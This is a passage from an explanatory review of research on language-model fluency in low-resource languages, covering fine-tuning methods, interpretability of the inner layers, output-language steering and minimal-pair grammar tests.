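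Neither study measured fluency. Kew and colleagues compared helpfulness, and found that machine-translated fine-tuning conversations worked as well as ones people had written in the language. Shaham and colleagues judged their models against ones trained on machine translations, so if translated answers make a model's writing stilted, this comparison could easily fail to show it.

### Norwegian without translated answers

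Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested exactly this in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. They wanted a model that follows instructions in fluent Norwegian, without any Norwegian examples of instructions and answers to learn from. Their recipe has three stages:

1. Continue the pretraining of a multilingual model on Norwegian text. The team used NorMistral, which an earlier project had built in this way from Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters.
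2. Fine-tune the model on 1,000 English conversations, going through them once, so that it learns to answer requests.
3. Give the model Norwegian requests, have it write its own answers, and reward the better ones.

In the third stage the model writes eight answers to each request and an LLM judge grades them. If $r_i$ is the grade of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight grades, the answer's advantage is

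$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The model reads requests machine-translated from English, but it learns to write Norwegian only from sentences it produced itself.

The judge was the standard instruction-following version of Mistral Nemo. It graded qualities such as correctness and conciseness using an English reference answer, and its instructions did not mention fluency. The team chose a model that wrote poor Norwegian so that any fluency in the final model could not have come from the judge.

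For comparison, they fine-tuned NorMistral in the usual way, training it to reproduce answers that a strong translation system had translated from English. They used the same requests as for the first model. The third model in the comparison was Mistral Nemo itself.

Five native speakers then compared pairs of the models' answers to 100 requests and said which answer was more fluent or whether they were equally fluent. Each rater spent 15 to 20 hours on the 300 pairs. The table gives each model's average win rate against the other two, with ties counting as half a win, and its automatic fluency score.

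| Model | Average win rate | Automatic fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for its own answers | 79.7% | 92.2 |
| Trained on translated answers | 60.0% | 85.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 10.3% | 65.3 |

The model trained on its own answers had a win rate of 67.5% against the one trained on translations. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so if a tie counts as half a win, it won roughly 51 of every 100 comparisons and lost 16. Samuel and colleagues describe both models as very fluent in Norwegian and attribute the difference to occasional traces of translationese.

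The table also shows a larger gap, with even the model trained on translations beating Mistral Nemo in 87.5% of comparisons. These two models share an ancestor and differ most obviously in the extra Norwegian pretraining, but their fine-tuning also differed, and Mistral's developers have not published how they fine-tuned Nemo. For a user who wants good Norwegian, the extra pretraining probably matters more than the choice of fine-tuning method.

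### Why a little translation does harm

Human ratings are too slow for testing many variants, so the team built the automatic scorer, another copy of NorMistral that learned to tell better Norwegian from worse. Its training pairs came from two sources. One was sentences by language learners, each paired with a corrected version. The other was sentences by native writers, each paired with the result of translating it into English and back. The scorer learned to give the better text $w$ in each pair a higher score $f$ than the worse text $l$, by minimising

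$$-\ln\sigma\big(f(w)-f(l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Where the human raters had agreed on a winner, the scorer picked the same one 85.5% of the time. Individual raters matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, so the scorer is about as reliable as one native speaker, at least on these models.

With it, the team varied the second stage and repeated the third each time.

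| Second-stage text | Final fluency score |
|---|---|
| English conversations, one pass | 94.2 |
| English conversations, two passes | 93.2 |
| English conversations, four passes | 92.8 |
| The same conversations in machine-translated Norwegian, one pass | 91.0 |

English is the safer choice for the Norwegian model, although the English conversations cause a problem at first. The model starts answering some Norwegian requests in English, so its fluency score at the beginning of the third stage is only 87.5. Samuel and colleagues found that its Norwegian was still good. The model had learned to answer some requests in the wrong language, and about 50 training steps of the third stage corrected this.

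Translated answers do a different kind of damage, because ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the example answer, including phrasing that no Norwegian would choose. This works against what the model learned from real Norwegian text. The third stage cannot easily undo the damage, since it rewards whichever of the model's own eight answers the judge thinks is best, and all eight may sound slightly translated.

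The differences in the table are small, and the team does not appear to have repeated these runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of that variation. They trained the model with eight different judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, and the resulting models all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the resulting model was 0.07. Four passes of English give a score within the range of those eight models, so the apparent harm from longer English training may be noise. The score for translated text falls below that range, so the effect of translated text is more believable.

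Translation quality also matters. Models fine-tuned directly on translated answers scored 85.7 for fluency with the best translation system, 75.5 with a system built for 200 languages, and 68.2 with a small English-to-Germanic one. Most languages have weaker translation systems than Norwegian does, so this method would probably produce less fluent models for them.

Norwegian is also a favourable case because researchers have had enough text to pretrain several models on it, even though it has only about five million speakers. The method protects fluency that the model already has. It is of little use for a language that has too little text for the first stage, or one that no available judge can understand.

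### When fine-tuning has to supply the language

For many languages, hardly any fine-tuning text is available unless it is translated or machine-written. *Kakugo*, a project by Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026), produces such text for 54 languages. A large model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, generates requests in the target language, answers them, and translates 15,000 English conversations. The project then trains a small model, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, with about three billion parameters, on the results. The process needs only the name of the language and costs less than $50.

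The test closest to writing was translation from English, scored by how many characters and words the output shared with a human translation. Before fine-tuning, Granite averaged 20.0 across the fourteen languages the team studied closely. Training sets of about 6.5 million tokens lowered the average slightly, to 18 to 19, whichever mix of generated and translated text the team used. The full sets, with 23 to 77 million tokens, raised the average to 30.7. Māori rose from 11.3 to 36.7 and Scottish Gaelic from 10.4 to 32.3, while Bengali, which Granite already handled well, fell from 37.4 to 36.5.

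Fine-tuning Granite was quite different from fine-tuning PaLM 2 on 40 examples. Granite needed tens of millions of tokens because it was learning the languages themselves, which a model normally does in pretraining. The text did expose Granite to the languages, but as another model writes them. The warning from the Norwegian results applies only in part, because NorMistral had native-like fluency to lose, while Granite had very little Māori.

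How well the Kakugo models write is mostly unknown. One native speaker each of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba, all members of the team, compared answers from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the fine-tuned model, but they chose the better answer overall and did not rate fluency separately. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the large model does not know the language, and that it may spread translationese. Their evidence that GPT-OSS writes coherently in all these languages comes from a preliminary look at its output.

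Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, did ask speakers about the quality of the language. The team, from the telecoms company Orange, adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 models to Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mainly in Senegal. They could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text. Their fine-tuning set has 109 million tokens, mostly Wolof produced by Google Translate.

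After this first stage, they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, nearly all in English and none in Wolof. Finally, they averaged the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models to recover skills that the Wolof training had weakened. The table shows scores on tasks that require producing Wolof text, on a scale where random text scores 0.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
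|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning on Wolof | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| After averaging | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the only stage that contains Wolof. In an earlier trial with a seven-billion-parameter model, continued pretraining on the 13 million tokens of raw text before fine-tuning raised the score only from 0.26 to 0.27, and the model's understanding of Wolof got worse.

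These scores measure fluency poorly. They rely partly on an LLM judge and partly on METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference text. When Lecorvé and colleagues compared METEOR with native speakers' ratings of how well 50 translations kept the meaning, the correlation was only 0.12. Wolof spelling varies, and a good sentence may share few words with the reference.

Twelve Wolof speakers provided better evidence by comparing the finished eight-billion-parameter model, an adapted Qwen3, with four others without knowing which was which. They judged the quality of the Wolof separately from correctness. The results, converted into each model's chance of winning a comparison, were 60% for both versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, 59% for the adapted Qwen3, 55% for an earlier Wolof model and 16% for the original Qwen3. Fine-tuning thus took the model from almost no usable Wolof to about the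 level of a leading commercial system of 2025.

That level might still be well below a good human writer, because the speakers only compared models with each other. They were also Orange employees, and they did not rate the intermediate stages. No version of the model was trained on a comparable amount of text by Wolof writers, presumably because so little exists, so it is also unknown how much using translated text affected the model's Wolof. Two native speakers gave Google's Wolof 4.78 out of 5 for linguistic quality, but they read single sentences, where translationese is harder to notice than in a long answer.

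### Skills that transfer without any writing

English fine-tuning can nonetheless greatly improve a model's performance in another language, as long as the task involves no writing. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied decision models, which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Software uses them, for example, to route customer requests or block harmful ones. In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8 on 24,000 examples, with or without English examples of four tasks, and tested it on those tasks in Tamil. None of the fine-tuning data in these runs was in Tamil.

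| Task in Tamil | Accuracy without English examples of the task | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice maths | 55.7% | 84.3% |
| Deciding when to call a software tool | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Spotting toxic text | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant | 93.7% | 67.0% |

Maths and tool use in Tamil improved greatly, and the model can only have learned them from English. But training on English relevance judgments made the model much worse at judging relevance in Tamil, while its English accuracy stayed within three points of its earlier level. Adding 2,000 Tamil examples from other tasks did not improve maths or tool use, but it raised scores by eight to ten points on the tasks those examples covered.

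Pretraining still limited how much fine-tuning could help. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while Google's Gemma 4 was only 3.9 points less accurate. No mix of fine-tuning data that Du and colleagues tried reduced Qwen3.8's gap below about 12 points.

None of these models wrote a sentence of Tamil, so an accuracy of 84% in maths doesn't show whether a model would write Tamil fluently or produce the kind of nonsense that Llama 2 produced in Icelandic.

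## What happens inside the model when it writes in another language

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model's middle layers work out what to say in a form close to English and other well-supported languages, and its last few layers then translate it into the target language. This second step often fails when the target language is low-resource.

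Transfer from English and exposure to the target language may each explain part of how a model writes in that language. The model could learn the content largely from English, but it would need text in the target language to learn how to express it.

### Reading the inner layers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. It passes this list through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adjusts the numbers to take account of the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely a token's list matches the hidden state, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

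Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can make this comparison early, at any layer they like. This technique is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For a prompt $x$, the probabilities after layer $i$ are

$$p_i(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_u\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h_i(x))\big).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the hidden state after layer $i$, norm rescales it to a standard size, and $W_u$ contains the stored lists for all the tokens. Multiplying $W_u$ by the rescaled state gives each token a score, called its logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

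Suppose a model is translating the Spanish word *gato* into Marathi. The lens might show *cat* as the most probable output after layer 26 and a Marathi word after layer 32. If the Marathi word is wrong, the model seems to have identified the meaning but failed to express it in Marathi.

The lens works best near the end of the model because training prepares only the last layer's states for comparison with the stored lists. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that readings from early layers can be unreliable. A reading also shows only what a researcher can decode from a state, which later layers may not use.

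### Where translation fails

Bafna and colleagues took 400 English words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect their equivalents, including synonyms, in 36 languages. They then asked two eight-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of the 36 languages.

They counted a word as right at an inner layer if the lens gave a correct translation in any language except the source language. At the last layer, the word had to be right in the target language. If $N$ is the number of words, $R_{\text{inner}}$ the number that were right at some inner layer and $R_{\text{final}}$ the number that were right at the end, then

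$$\text{translation loss}=R_{\text{inner}}-R_{\text{final}},\qquad \text{share of failure}=\frac{R_{\text{inner}}-R_{\text{final}}}{N-R_{\text{final}}}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 100 words, a model gets 70 right at some inner layer but only 30 right in its final output. The translation loss is therefore 40 words, or 57% of the model's 70 failures. The other 43% are words for which the model did not represent the correct meaning at any inner layer.

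In the experiment, translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. The table gives averages over all target languages.

| Source language | Words right at some inner layer, Aya-23 | Share of failure due to translation, Aya-23 | Share of failure due to translation, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
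| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya-23 mostly failed to identify the meaning of the Telugu words, so it had little to translate. Translation caused more failures than identifying meaning in every language pair for Aya-23 and in 90% of pairs for Llama 3.1, excluding pairs with Telugu as the source or English as the target. From Spanish into Marathi, translation accounted for 91.1% of Llama 3.1's failures.

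The two steps are not fully independent. When Aya-23 translated from Spanish, its word accuracy at an inner layer was 32.9 percentage points lower into Amharic than into English, so its Amharic translations would still be less accurate even if the final step were perfect.

The method probably exaggerates the role of translation because it scores the inner layers much more leniently than the final answer. An inner answer counts if it is correct at any layer and in any of 35 languages, while the final answer has to match Google's list for one language. A good Tamil synonym that Google omits counts as a translation failure. A model that repeats the Spanish word *animal* at an inner layer gets credit for understanding it, because the word is also English. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the general pattern, since final accuracy fell sharply in low-resource languages while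 inner accuracy stayed fairly high.

It is less clear whether the result extends to real writing, which needs agreement, word order and idiom as well as the right words. A test of single words cannot show whether English syntax carries over into the target language. Both models are also small and date from 2024. Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its inner accuracy was about the same, but it got more words right in its final output, so translation's share of the failures fell but remained high. Larger models thus seem to improve mainly at the translation step.

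*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found another sign of trouble in the last layers of models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In these layers, Hebrew tokens kept going to the same small group of experts. The paper's explanation is that the models were trained on enough English to develop many routes through these layers, but too little Hebrew to do the same. This is plausible, though relying on a few experts does not necessarily produce bad Hebrew.

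### Is the inner language English?

Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the middle layers of Llama 2 favour English even when the model is working in another language. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports the same pattern in two seven-billion-parameter models completing Chinese sentences. Results like these led to the popular claim that language models "think in English".

Bafna and colleagues found that English made up 48.5% of the correct answers in the inner layers of Llama 3.1, but only 30.7% in Aya-23, which has more multilingual training. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. In the middle layers, the mix of languages was similar whatever the target language.

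Even these figures may depend on the method used to measure them. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states. One method ignores the vocabulary and matches each state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. They found much less English with this method than with the logit lens, especially in models such as Llama 3.1. In the later layers of Apertus, the Swiss model trained on 1,811 languages, they found little English with either method. They could not say which method is right because there is no independent record of a model's inner language.

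Changing the hidden states experimentally avoids part of this problem. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence. If the control works just as well, the state must carry information about the output language rather than about the sentence.

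In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, they found three stages:

1. At layers 15 and 16, a state from a run that was translating into English switched most outputs to English, and it made no difference which sentence the state came from.
2. At layer 17, the content began to matter. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from a successful run of the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. A state from another question left it near the 25% that guessing would give.
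3. Switches to most languages other than English came only at layers 22 to 24, and they often failed. About 44% of Khmer outputs turned into Chinese, but only 8% switched between Ukrainian and Russian.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B showed the same order at different depths. Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start with English as the default, then add the content, and settle the target language last. This fits the translation barrier hypothesis and extends it to whole sentences. But the states that switched outputs to English came from prompts that asked for English. They show that an instruction to write English takes effect early, but don't establish that the model passes through English before writing Kashmiri. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one position in the prompt, and the model may store information about the target language elsewhere.

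Similar representations across languages don't settle the question either, since Zhou and colleagues found them in models that shared no training. The safest conclusion is that many languages share much of the processing in the middle layers, and that English has a privileged place there in models trained mostly on English.

### How the wrong language gets in

A model can also produce a good answer in the wrong language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied where this happens in *Language Confusion Gate*. They had Qwen3-8B translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose human translations contained no Latin letters. They then examined the probabilities wherever a token from the wrong language appeared.

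The wrong-language token was the most probable one in 56.74% of these cases, so always picking the most probable token would not prevent those errors. But a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time.

Part of the explanation lies in the stored lists that the model compares with its hidden state. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_k$ the list for token $k$, the token's score is

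$$\text{logit}_k=h\cdot e_k=\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_k\rVert\cos\theta_k.$$

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and $\lVert e_k\rVert$ is the length of the token's list, treated as an arrow. A token can therefore score highly just because its arrow is long. Suppose a Hebrew token has a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 1.0, while an English one has a cosine of 0.27 and a length of 1.2. Since $\lVert h\rVert$ is the same for both, we can compare them by multiplying cosine by length, which gives 0.300 for the Hebrew token and 0.324 for the English one. The English token scores higher even though the Hebrew token's direction is a closer match.

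In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.6% of Latin-script tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. The logit lens uses the same vectors, so this imbalance might also help explain why it finds so much English in the inner layers, although nobody seems to have tested that. Vector length can't explain every slip into the wrong language, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, models also confuse English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors.

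The prompt can also make a model slip into another script. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant foreign-language sentence to factual questions in English. A Hindi sentence made Llama 3.1 8B switch script in some answers, while three other models declined to answer more often.

Zhang and colleagues address this with a small network, or gate, that uses the final hidden state to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable for the next token. If a token from a forbidden group might come up, the gate blocks it. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%. *TLPO* (2026) instead retrains the model, adjusting the probabilities of the most likely next tokens at the point where the wrong language begins.

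The gate sorts tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and a "low-resource" group for every other script. It cannot stop English from entering a text in Swahili, Yoruba or Irish, because they also use Latin letters. The "low-resource" group includes Arabic and Korean, which have plenty of training text. The finding about the top three tokens may not hold for a language that barely appears in the model's training data.

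### Steering the output language

Researchers can also intervene earlier, by changing the hidden states as the model writes. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, ran translations of the same sentences through a model and averaged the hidden states for each language. Subtracting the average over all languages removes most of the shared content and leaves a vector $r$ for each language. To move an answer from the language of the question to another language, they change each state $h$ to

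$$\hat h = h+\alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{source}}}{\lVert r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{source}}\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They do this at every layer, without retraining the model.

They tested the method on questions that came with an instruction to answer in a different language, and counted an answer as correct only if it was also in that language.

| Model and target language | Lines in the right language, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
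|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Basque | 48.1% → 92.1% | 16.2% → 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 38.6% → 72.4% | 22.2% → 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, Basque | 48.0% → 81.1% | 8.6% → 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, Swahili | 44.1% → 60.0% | 7.1% → 13.6% |
| Gemma 2, Basque | 19.3% → 53.5% | 4.6% → 15.2% |
| Gemma 2, Swahili | 10.6% → 43.9% | 13.6% → 18.7% |

Steering made the models write much more Basque and Swahili, but correct answers remained rare, and in Llama they became rarer. A version that learned how to steer from 4,400 examples raised Llama's correct answers to 23.9% in Basque and 25.8% in Swahili. None of these figures measures fluency. However, Sterz and colleagues show one steered answer in French that is correct but ungrammatical, even though Llama normally writes French well.

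*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that strong or badly placed steering could change the meaning of an answer or turn it into gibberish. A good measure therefore has to check more than which language the output is in.

Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, combine three checks in a measure they call adhered coherence. They give a model a short story in one language and steer it to write the last sentence in another. The sentence passes only if

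- a classifier identifies it as the target language;
- its meaning is closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, according to a model that compares sentences across languages;
- its log-perplexity is at most two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in the target language.

They compute perplexity with a simple model that counts short sequences of words, because a neural model might give repetitive text a good score.

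The third check comes closest to measuring fluency, but it compares the model's steered writing with its unsteered writing, not with a native speaker's. It can detect damage from steering, but if the model's Hindi is ordinarily stilted, steered Hindi that is just as stilted will pass.

Michaelov and colleagues tested ways to switch a model's language by changing its hidden states, using eight models in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Their method makes the smallest change that moves a hidden state into the region a classifier associates with the target language. In five of the eight models, it beat the usual approach of adding a fixed vector. It could switch all eight into English, but it often failed to switch EuroLLM and Gemma 3 from English into other languages. The study included no low-resource language.

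*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested steering, which changes a model's internal activations to make it answer in a chosen language, on Llama 3.1 8B. The test used open-ended questions in 32 languages, including some low-resource ones. Scores combined the share of answers in the target language with their relevance, as judged by another model. Steering averaged 84.5 out of 100, while a plain English instruction such as "Respond in German" averaged 67.7. For several languages with less text, however, the instruction scored higher than steering.

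| Target language | Instruction in English | Steering with a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 70.6 | 95.4 |
| Hindi | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 |

Llama's scores with a plain instruction suggest that it does have some Swahili and Maltese to steer towards. The problem with steering may be the vectors, which perhaps capture a language poorly when the model has seen little of it. Tibetan is a better candidate for a language that Llama lacks, since neither steering nor a plain instruction worked.

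Steering can also be used to improve the quality of the text. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between human-written text and the same text after translation into another language and back. Samuel and colleagues used a similar contrast to train their Norwegian fluency scorer. Cegin and colleagues had models write labelled examples in eleven languages, trained small classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on human text. With Llama 3.1 8B writing in Amharic, the quality vector raised the classifiers' scores by 11 to 13 points, but only by 1 to 5 points when the prompt already included Amharic examples. The text became more useful for training, though this might reflect greater variety as much as better Amharic.

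### When the model lacks the words

The gate, the retraining method and steering all change which of its existing options a model uses. They can help when a model has learned the Hebrew word but writes the English one, though they cannot supply a word it never learned. A translation failure in Bafna and colleagues' experiment could be either kind of problem.

A model blocked from writing in one wrong language may write in another instead. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma 3 to translate English into Kashmiri, a classifier labelled 91.8% of the outputs as Hindi. The classifier may have mislabelled some of them, because it could mistake Kashmiri written in Hindi's script for Hindi. But the translations also scored very poorly for quality, so blocking every Latin letter would not have produced good Kashmiri.

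For some languages, models fail even at the first step, understanding the words. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of word knowledge, found that six models scored near zero at producing words in Mossi, a language of Burkina Faso, and only slightly better at understanding them. Improving a model's last layers would do little for such a language.

A more direct remedy is to put the missing words in the prompt. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) did this for Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, and one GPT model's off-target rate fell from 31% to 6%. Giving the model example sentences instead lowered the rate only to 19%. The model still had to supply the grammar, but it could probably draw much of that from Indonesian, which is closely related to Minangkabau, so a language with no large relative would be a harder test.

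## Automatic tests of grammar and naturalness

A native speaker can quickly tell whether a page of Irish reads well, but researchers can rarely find enough speakers to read everything that dozens of models write. They can use two kinds of automatic test instead. Minimal-pair tests check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Statistical tests compare a large sample of a model's writing with native speakers' writing. People still need to supply the correct sentences or the native writing, but they only have to do so once.

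### Scoring a pair of sentences

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, one correct and one incorrect:

*The boats in the harbour are old.*

*The boats in the harbour is old.*

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. These two sentences are identical up to *harbour*, so only the last two words matter. Suppose the model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

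| Verb | Probability of the verb | Probability of *old* after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *are* | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.00024 |
| *is* | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00010 |

The correct sentence is 2.4 times as probable, so the model passes. Its score is the share of pairs it passes,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s^+,s^-)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[P(s^+)>P(s^-)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $s^+$ the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%.

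The test needs two sentences because probability depends on meaning as well as grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m).$$

Here $m$ is a message that someone might want to express, and $g$ records whether they express it grammatically. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge" because people write about one moon far more often than about several. In a good minimal pair, both sentences express nearly the same message, so $P(m)$ hardly affects the comparison. Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and confirmed them on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

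If a pair is built carelessly, word frequency can again distort the comparison. A model might give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" just because *he* is much more common than *Cordelia*.

### Agreement in 101 languages

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, generated 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages without writing any by hand. They drew on Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked each word's grammatical role, and on UniMorph, a database of word forms. Their program works in four steps:

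1. It finds sentences that contain a subject and its verb or participle.
2. It checks whether the language requires the two to agree. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 99% of the time in Dutch but only 16% of the time in Turkish. A singular verb is therefore no mistake in Turkish, and the program makes no such pairs.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.
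4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each type, chosen to balance easy and hard sentences.

The researchers tested 42 models and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. In the table, "low" covers the 60% of languages with the smallest shares and "high" the 10% with the largest. Post-training means fine-tuning and the other steps that turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant.

| Model | Low | Middle | High | English |
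|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| The same after post-training | 80.3% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| The same after post-training | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

Every model did better in languages with more web text. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for explicit knowledge about grammar.

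To check whether languages with little web text just have harder agreement systems, Jumelet and colleagues also tested the Goldfish models, the small single-language models that Zhou and colleagues compared. Each was trained on at most a gigabyte of text, so the large languages have no great advantage. Among these models, accuracy did not rise with a language's share of the web. The gap in the large models therefore probably comes from how much text they were trained on in each language, rather than from the languages themselves.

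| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 770 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Amharic | 112 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Welsh | 1,120 | 94.0% | 90.3% | 99.4% |
| Faroese | 232 | 88.4% | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| Wolof | 705 | 86.1% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 96.9% |

In Northern Sami, Llama 3 did far worse than a model with less than 1/500 as many parameters. Whatever Llama learned about agreement from English helped it much less than a modest amount of Sami text helped the smaller model. Northern Sami is an extreme case, though, and across the 70 languages with a Goldfish model, the small models averaged 93.8%, compared with 93.2% for Gemma 3 and 92.6% for Llama 3.

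Post-training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, after allowing for model size and family. The drop was much larger in some cases, such as Wolof, where Gemma 3 fell from 85.0% to 69.2%. This fits the evidence from Norwegian that fine-tuning can damage fluency, but the test may exaggerate the harm. A chat model has learned to answer requests, so its probabilities for a bare sentence may be a poorer guide to how it writes. Jumelet and colleagues also presented the sentences to Gemma 3 in its usual chat format, but this did not help.

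Tokenisers also affect the scores. Models were more likely to fail a pair when the tokeniser split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one.

### Beyond agreement

MultiBLiMP covers only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. A model can get every test item right and still put words in the wrong order, choose the wrong case or write unidiomatically. The test also over-represents Indo-European languages, which tend to have this kind of agreement and more annotated text.

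The test set has only 28 pairs for Irish. A personal ending on an Irish verb replaces the subject pronoun, which often leaves no separate subject for the verb to disagree with. Each pair is worth 3.6 percentage points, so a few pairs can change a score substantially. Llama 3 70B scored 78.6% before post-training and 89.3% after it, a difference of three pairs.

In *Irish-BLiMP*, McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) criticise this thin coverage and offer 1,020 pairs of their own. Three fluent speakers wrote them by hand from grammar books, covering eleven areas of grammar. One pair contrasts *Labhróidh Liam amárach* ("Liam will speak tomorrow") with the incorrect *Liam labhróidh amárach*, which puts the subject first, as in English. Another contrasts *cailín bocht* ("poor girl") with the incorrect *cailín bhocht*. The word for "girl" is grammatically masculine, so the first consonant of the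 adjective after it doesn't change.

Three native speakers judged all the Irish-BLiMP pairs and chose the intended sentence 90.1% of the time, which is about as much agreement as one can expect. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart, reports that individual raters agreed with the label in 88.6% of their judgments on BLiMP, the 2020 English test on which these benchmarks are modelled. Irish-BLiMP follows the official written standard, so dialect may explain some of the disagreement among its raters.

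GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 73.5%. Three closed models averaged 68.8%, while the downloadable ones averaged 50.7%, which is close to chance.

The downloadable models' poor result is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because McGiff and colleagues showed them both sentences in a multiple-choice question and checked whether they answered A or B, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. Hu and colleagues argue that such questions underestimate a model's grasp of grammar, because answering also requires understanding the question. The results support this argument. When the prompt included five solved examples, Llama 4 Scout rose from 47.2% to 68.7% and GPT-5 to 81.1%. Five examples can hardly teach a model much Irish, so Llama must already have learned some grammar that the test without examples didn't detect. Even with the examples, GPT-5 scored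 well below the speakers.

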